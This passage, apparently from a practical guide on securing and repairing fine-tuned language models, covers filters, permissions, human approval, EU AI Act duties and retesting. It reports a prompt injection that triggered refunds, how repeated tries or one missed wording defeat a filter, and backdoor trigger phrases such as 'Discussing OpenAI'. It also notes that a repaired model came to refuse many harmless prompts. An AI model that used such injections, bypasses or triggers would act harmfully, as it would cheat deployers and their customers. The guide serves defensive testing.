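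Tan and colleagues tested another filter, which rejects unnatural-looking text, and it didn't lower their attack's success rate at all. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the rate on the Llama 2 7B models only from 69.6% to 64.8%.

Output filters check the model's answers and suit content with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, known customer records or links to websites outside an approved list. They are weaker when the same information can appear in many forms. For example, a filter that looks for a full address may miss one that the model splits across two replies.

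A filter also has to withstand repeated attempts. In the shop example, a prompt injection triggered a refund in 12% of tries. If a filter blocked a random 90% of the successful injections, the rate would fall to 1.2%, and the chance of at least one refund in 24 tries would drop from 95% to 25%. After about 250 tries, that chance would be back to 95%. If the filter consistently missed one wording, an attacker who found that wording could bypass the filter every time.

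Removing a permission, as the shop did with refunds, gives firmer protection because it doesn't depend on how often the injection works. If the product needs to issue refunds, the server can cap their size and number and check that the customer returned the goods.

Human approval works in much the same way for rare, costly actions. The reviewer should see the original order and payment records, because an injected instruction can also distort the model's summary of them. A person who spends one minute on each of 400 requests a day has almost seven hours of work and may start approving them without reading. Human approval is therefore better reserved for large or unusual refunds, with strict automatic limits on the rest.

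A team should record such a defect as contained, and name the control that contains it. The risk returns if someone reconnects the tool, switches off the filter or uses the same weights in another product.

### Who can make the repair

An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it has no duty to customers it has no contract with, and it can't recall copies already downloaded. The correction doesn't reach existing fine-tuned models, so each company has to notice the new release, fine-tune it and replace its old model. A company can't safely assume that its old adapter will work on the corrected weights, because it trained the adapter to fit the old ones.

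The company that holds the weights can use any of the repairs above. It can also keep a flawed version indefinitely, which is useful for reproducing a finding but dangerous if a server loads that version by mistake.

The provider of a commercial model can repair its weights or filters for every customer at once, and customers may not know that anything has changed. A dated version name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, helps a customer keep to one release, but the provider's filters may still change. The provider can also retire the model.

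Customers can change their own training data, prompts, filters and permissions. They can also retrain the model while the fine-tuning service is open, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. When OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, its customers will have to rely on controls outside the model or switch to another one. Before signing a contract, a customer should ask how the provider announces changes, how long it keeps old versions and whom to contact about a defect.

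Fine-tuning someone else's general-purpose model can also make a company a provider under the European Union's AI Act. Providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

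If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of a fixed amount, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only its modification. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and are not binding, and the Commission can revise the threshold.

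Most fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would have taken 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 50,000 conversations of 500 tokens, three times over, takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 67,000 times fewer than the threshold. A company below the threshold can still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

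### Testing the repair

The first test after a repair is a rerun of the one that failed, using the exact files and settings that the company will release. The rerun needs enough attempts to detect an improvement. If an injection used to work in 12% of tries, 24 failed injections in a row would be good evidence that the rate has fallen, but showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 in a row.

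The team should then test the repaired model with attacks that played no part in the repair. A model trained to refuse 50 prompts may have learned to refuse little else. One way to check is to set aside half of the known attacks before the repair begins and write some new ones afterwards. For a backdoor, the new tests should include fragments of the trigger and similar phrases. In one of Li and colleagues' Llama 2 models, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of harmful prompts, and "OpenAI" alone worked on 64%.

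The team then runs the full set of tests, because a repair can damage something else. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that refused every harmful prompt in its test but also refused 15.6% of harmless prompts, up from 2.8%. A team that counted only harmful answers would have called that model a success. The tests should therefore cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, ordinary customer questions and the task itself.

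Safety should be measured on more than one benchmark. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, it looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. The judge's labels can also be misleading. When they trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of those answers unsafe. Safe LoRA appeared to cut that model's harmful answers from 48.7% to 4.5%, but some of the improvement probably came from making the answers readable again. A person should read a sample of answers from before and after the repair.

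A repaired model needs a new check when any of these things happens:

- The team changes the base model, training data, adapter, merging or quantisation.
- Someone edits the chat template or system prompt, or updates the software that loads the model.
- The product gains a tool, a permission, a data source or a new group of users.
- Someone changes or removes a filter, usage limit or approval step that contains a known defect.
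- The provider announces a new version, or the model's answers change without explanation.
- A researcher publishes a relevant attack, or a supplier reports a defect in the base model or its files.
- An incident occurs, or the date arrives on which someone's written acceptance of a risk expires.

The amount of rechecking can depend on what changed. After a template change, the team should compare the new template with the old one and rerun the behavioural tests, while a new base model needs every check from the file scan onwards. For a hosted model, the customer should also run a small, fixed set of prompts every week, because the provider may change something without telling anyone.
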